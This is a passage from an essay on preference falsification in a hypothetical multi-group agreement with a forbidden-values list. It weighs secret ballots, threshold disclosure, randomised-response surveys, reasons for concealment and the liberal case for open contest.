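
A secret ballot would help if sixty groups privately wanted to take belief in retribution off the forbidden list but each thought it was alone. They could vote to remove it without revealing their views.

Kuran thinks regular secret ballots keep public opinion from drifting too far from private opinion, but that they correct only part of the distortion, for two reasons. When an issue is dangerous enough, all the serious candidates may take the same position, so voters have no way to support another. Candidates also hold positions on many issues, so people can easily misread what a victory means. If a party that opposes a reform wins because of its tax policy, people may conclude that voters dislike the reform.

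A direct vote on each forbidden value would avoid both problems, but someone would have to propose it, and a group that proposed a vote on retribution, for example, would draw suspicion. The agreement could avoid this by scheduling votes on every forbidden value, perhaps once a generation. Even then, the votes would record what groups privately thought after years of hearing only one side, without the arguments that might have changed their minds.

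People also need to believe that the ballot is secret, and surveys have found that about a quarter of Americans doubt that theirs is. Secrecy is also fragile when only a hundred groups vote. If the vote is 99 to 1, the rule-makers know there is exactly one dissenter, and they may suspect which group it is.

Groups looking for trading partners would need names as well as totals. Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026), in *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, tested a way to get some names without frightening people. Each voter chooses a threshold, and the organisers publish the voter's name and vote only if at least that share of voters voted the same way.

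The researchers randomly assigned 298 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, to one of three voting methods. The students voted on whether transgender women should be allowed to compete in women's college sports, knowing that the university's chancellor would see the totals. About 80% thought that voting in favour was the more socially acceptable choice.

| Voting method | Abstained | Voted against | Votes published with names |
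|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 21.7% | 43.4% | 0% |
| Public | 37.1% | 22.9% | 62.9% |
| Threshold | 17.2% | 42.5% | 33.3% |

Among students who voted, a majority opposed the proposal when voting was anonymous, but a majority supported it when voting was public. The threshold method gave nearly the same result as the anonymous one while revealing a third of the students' votes, including about 30% of the votes against. Students on the less acceptable side were more cautious, with a median threshold of 75% compared with 45% on the other side. Only about a hundred students used each method, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between threshold and anonymous voting.

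In one version of the earlier example, thirty groups hide their values even though expulsion becomes impossible once twenty openly dissent. In that case, each group could file a sealed statement of its values, to be opened only if at least twenty groups had filed one. All thirty could then come forward together, without any group having to go first. But a hostile bloc could file false statements to reach twenty and expose the groups that really hold the excluded values. And if the rule-makers would expel thirty groups as readily as one, no threshold would protect them.

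Braghieri and colleagues' own model has similar limits. It works only when the stigma is strong enough to distort public votes but not so strong that avoiding it outweighs everything else. When galaxies are at stake, the stigma under an exclusion rule may well be too strong for the model to work. The model also needs plenty of people who abstain for ordinary reasons, such as illness, so that an unpublished vote doesn't reveal a stigmatised view. If there are too few, the organisers can pick some voters at random to vote anonymously. They can also use encryption so that no official sees the votes early.

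### Randomised response

A survey can also protect people by adding chance to their answers. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed giving each person a spinner that the interviewer can't see. Suppose it has a 70% chance of pointing to "I believe that suffering can be good in itself" and a 30% chance of pointing to "I do not believe this". The person says only whether the statement it points to is true of them. A "yes" could come from a believer or a non-believer, depending on the spin.

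If 30% of people hold the belief, the share who answer "yes" is

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Someone who knows only that 42% said "yes" can calculate that the true share is (0.42 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.3, or 30%.

The spinner protects people by adding noise, which makes the estimate less precise. With n respondents, the standard error is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / n) / 0.4,

or about 12 percentage points for 100 people and 4 for 1,000. Warner describes the choice of spinner as a way of dividing the burden between the two sides. A spinner closer to 50% protects the respondent better, but the interviewer then needs more respondents. The table shows the trade-off when 30% hold the belief.

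| Chance of the sensitive statement | Chance that a "yes" came from a believer | Standard error, 10 respondents | 100 respondents | 1,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39% | 79 points | 25 points | 8 points |
| 70% | 50% | 39 points | 12 points | 4 points |
| 80% | 63% | 26 points | 8 points | 3 points |

If the parties to the agreement were ten large groups, the results would be nearly worthless. Asking every group wouldn't solve the problem, because most of the error comes from the spinner. With the 70% spinner and a hundred groups, the method would usually be more accurate than a direct question only if about twelve or more of the thirty groups that hold the belief would lie when asked directly. The method would work much better for surveying the members of a large group than for surveying the groups themselves.

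The protection is also incomplete. A "yes" raises the chance that a group is a believer from 30% to 50%, and a nervous panel might exclude it on those odds. Repeating the survey weakens the protection further. If groups spun again every year for twenty years, a believer would say "yes" about 14 times and a non-believer about 6 times, so the panel could tell most of them apart.

The method assumes that people understand and follow the instructions. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) tested this with about 6,000 people recruited online. They played a dice game in which they could win $2 by lying about the result. In one version, they had to predict a roll and report whether they had been right. The researchers couldn't identify individual cheats, but they could estimate how many people had cheated because only one prediction in six should have been correct. In the other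 version, players had to roll a six, and the computer recorded the rolls. The researchers then asked people whether they had reported honestly, either directly or with one of three later variants of Warner's method.

People lied no less under two of the variants than when asked directly. In the third, the *crosswise model*, people answer two yes-or-no questions in their heads, one sensitive and one harmless, and say only whether the answers are the same. This missed fewer cheats but wrongly classed more honest people as cheats. Overall, none of the three did better than asking directly. An earlier review, mostly of face-to-face and paper surveys, had found randomised methods more accurate on average, though results varied a lot. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) defend the crosswise model in *More than random responding* against the suspicion that its results come mainly from people answering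 at random.

Even if the total were accurate, rule-makers who learned that 30% of the groups held a forbidden value might hire more inspectors rather than open the list to debate. A group that expected more inspectors would have a reason to lie even with the spinner's protection, because each group that holds the value and answers honestly raises the expected estimate by about one percentage point. The parties could reduce this fear by agreeing before the survey on what each result would lead to, such as a secret vote on the entry if the figure exceeded 20%. But they could not stop frightened groups from taking their own precautions.

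### Reasons to leave some values hidden

Some values should probably stay hidden, although the case for all these changes assumes that hidden values ought to come out. A group that openly preaches the joy of cruelty might win recruits, and the people it would like to torment would have to hear it. Forethought also worries that merely considering some ideas could make people likely to adopt them, after which they might be impossible to escape. Silence about such ideas, if they exist, could be very valuable.

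Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that a society that tolerates everything may be destroyed by people who tolerate nothing. But he thought it unwise to suppress intolerant ideas as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He would reserve force for movements that refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer arguments with violence. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls held that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if it is not tolerated, but that others should restrict its freedom only when they reasonably fear for their own security or for free institutions. The religious community obeys the agreement and is happy to argue, so neither philosopher gives much support for excluding it. They give more support for excluding a movement that plans to take over.

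Concealment can also keep the peace. In seventeenth-century Amsterdam, Catholics could not worship publicly, but the authorities usually left them alone if their churches didn't look like churches from the street. One congregation met in the attic of a canal house. The neighbours knew, but everybody could avoid a fight by not raising it. Groups that find one another's values horrifying might manage to share a galaxy on similar terms. But the Catholics didn't have to swear that they were Protestants to use the attic, so the example supports letting groups stay silent about their values much more than it supports a rule that they can satisfy only by lying on a form.

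Threats may also give people a reason to hide their values. Alice must know that Bob cares about animals before she can extort resources from him by threatening to mistreat them. Forethought does not discuss hiding one's values as a defence, but it seems to follow that Bob would be safer if she didn't know. People with good values are most at risk, because others can exploit their compassion. Forethought adds that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. It also doubts that all groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that the system would last.

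This is a strong reason for some secrecy, but Bob can't arrange a moral trade about animals without revealing that he cares about them. In the earlier example of near and distant star systems, honesty would increase group B's holdings from 20 to 30. If openness exposed B to a threat that could take half its holdings, B would still have more on average than by hiding its values, as long as the chance of that loss was below two in three. A more damaging threat would lower that threshold. A group might sensibly reveal its values only to a few trading partners it trusts.

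### The liberal case for open contest

Goldstein and Salib think societies do better when people with different values have to deal with one another. MacAskill has worried that people will avoid moral truths they would rather not hear. Goldstein and Salib reply that people who avoid other views lose chances to spread their own. A moral visionary who retreats to the desert can protect his beliefs but may die without followers, whereas a preacher who talks to everyone can win converts but may hear something that changes his own mind. If open discussion favours true ideas over catchy ones, moral views should improve over time.

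The mechanism depends heavily on that condition, which someone who worries about contagious ideas would deny. But even if the condition holds, hiding makes the mechanism fail. A group that falsely declares the majority's values gets the benefits of dealing with everyone without putting its own beliefs at risk.

Their argument about correcting mistakes depends less on whether truth wins debates. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, without knowing the best policy in advance. Losers accept the result because they may win next time. An exclusion rule takes that hope away from the groups it excludes, and gives hidden groups a reason not to complain about the rule. Mistakes in the rule could therefore last longer than mistakes in an ordinary law. The argument is weaker for harms that voters can't see, such as the loss of an idea that nobody remembers.

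A society that wants this kind of contest has to include some unpleasant participants. In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) criticises MacAskill for wanting to preserve many values while favouring open-minded and exploratory ones. Schliesser thinks accepting that people disagree deeply about morality means tolerating closed-minded views too. Drawing on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, Schliesser also argues that being implicated in ends one finds repugnant is a serious harm. A group forced to deny its belief in retribution has to act against its conscience, but including that group may make people who hate retribution feel implicated, because they share votes and resources with it.

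The liberal case seems stronger for values that thoughtful people have defended, such as retribution, because discussing them openly could correct somebody's mistake. There is a better case for letting a group keep quiet if it just enjoys hurting people, since it has few arguments for others to hear.

### If nobody were excluded

Abolishing the forbidden list would remove the official reward for lying, but not other groups' disapproval. Those groups could still refuse to trade with the religious community, keep it off committees or warn their children about it. The Berkeley students who voted publicly had no share to lose, yet their support for the less acceptable side was only about half as high as in the anonymous vote.

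The pressure might be much weaker, though. If disapproval subtracted 0.25 from the payoff of any group known to be beyond 0.7, and insincerity still subtracted 5 per unit, about five groups would hide, compared with 20 when they stood to lose a share worth 1. Silence caused only by disapproval should also be easier to break, because groups are safer when many speak openly.

But informal punishment has no written limit and no appeal. A group at 0.69 knows it is safe under a forbidden list. If the list were abolished, each of the other 99 groups could set its own limit, and a cautious group might try to satisfy the strictest. Some groups could then hide more, especially if the strictest groups controlled most of the trade. In that case, a modest official rule that protected everyone within its limits from boycotts might produce more honesty than no rule.

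The founders of an agreement could include protections for dissenters in its terms from the start. In *Insincere deliberation and democratic failure*, Kuran also called for public admiration for candour, which the founders could not create by writing it into the terms. A community deciding whether to admit that it believes in retribution would still have to guess how its neighbours would react.
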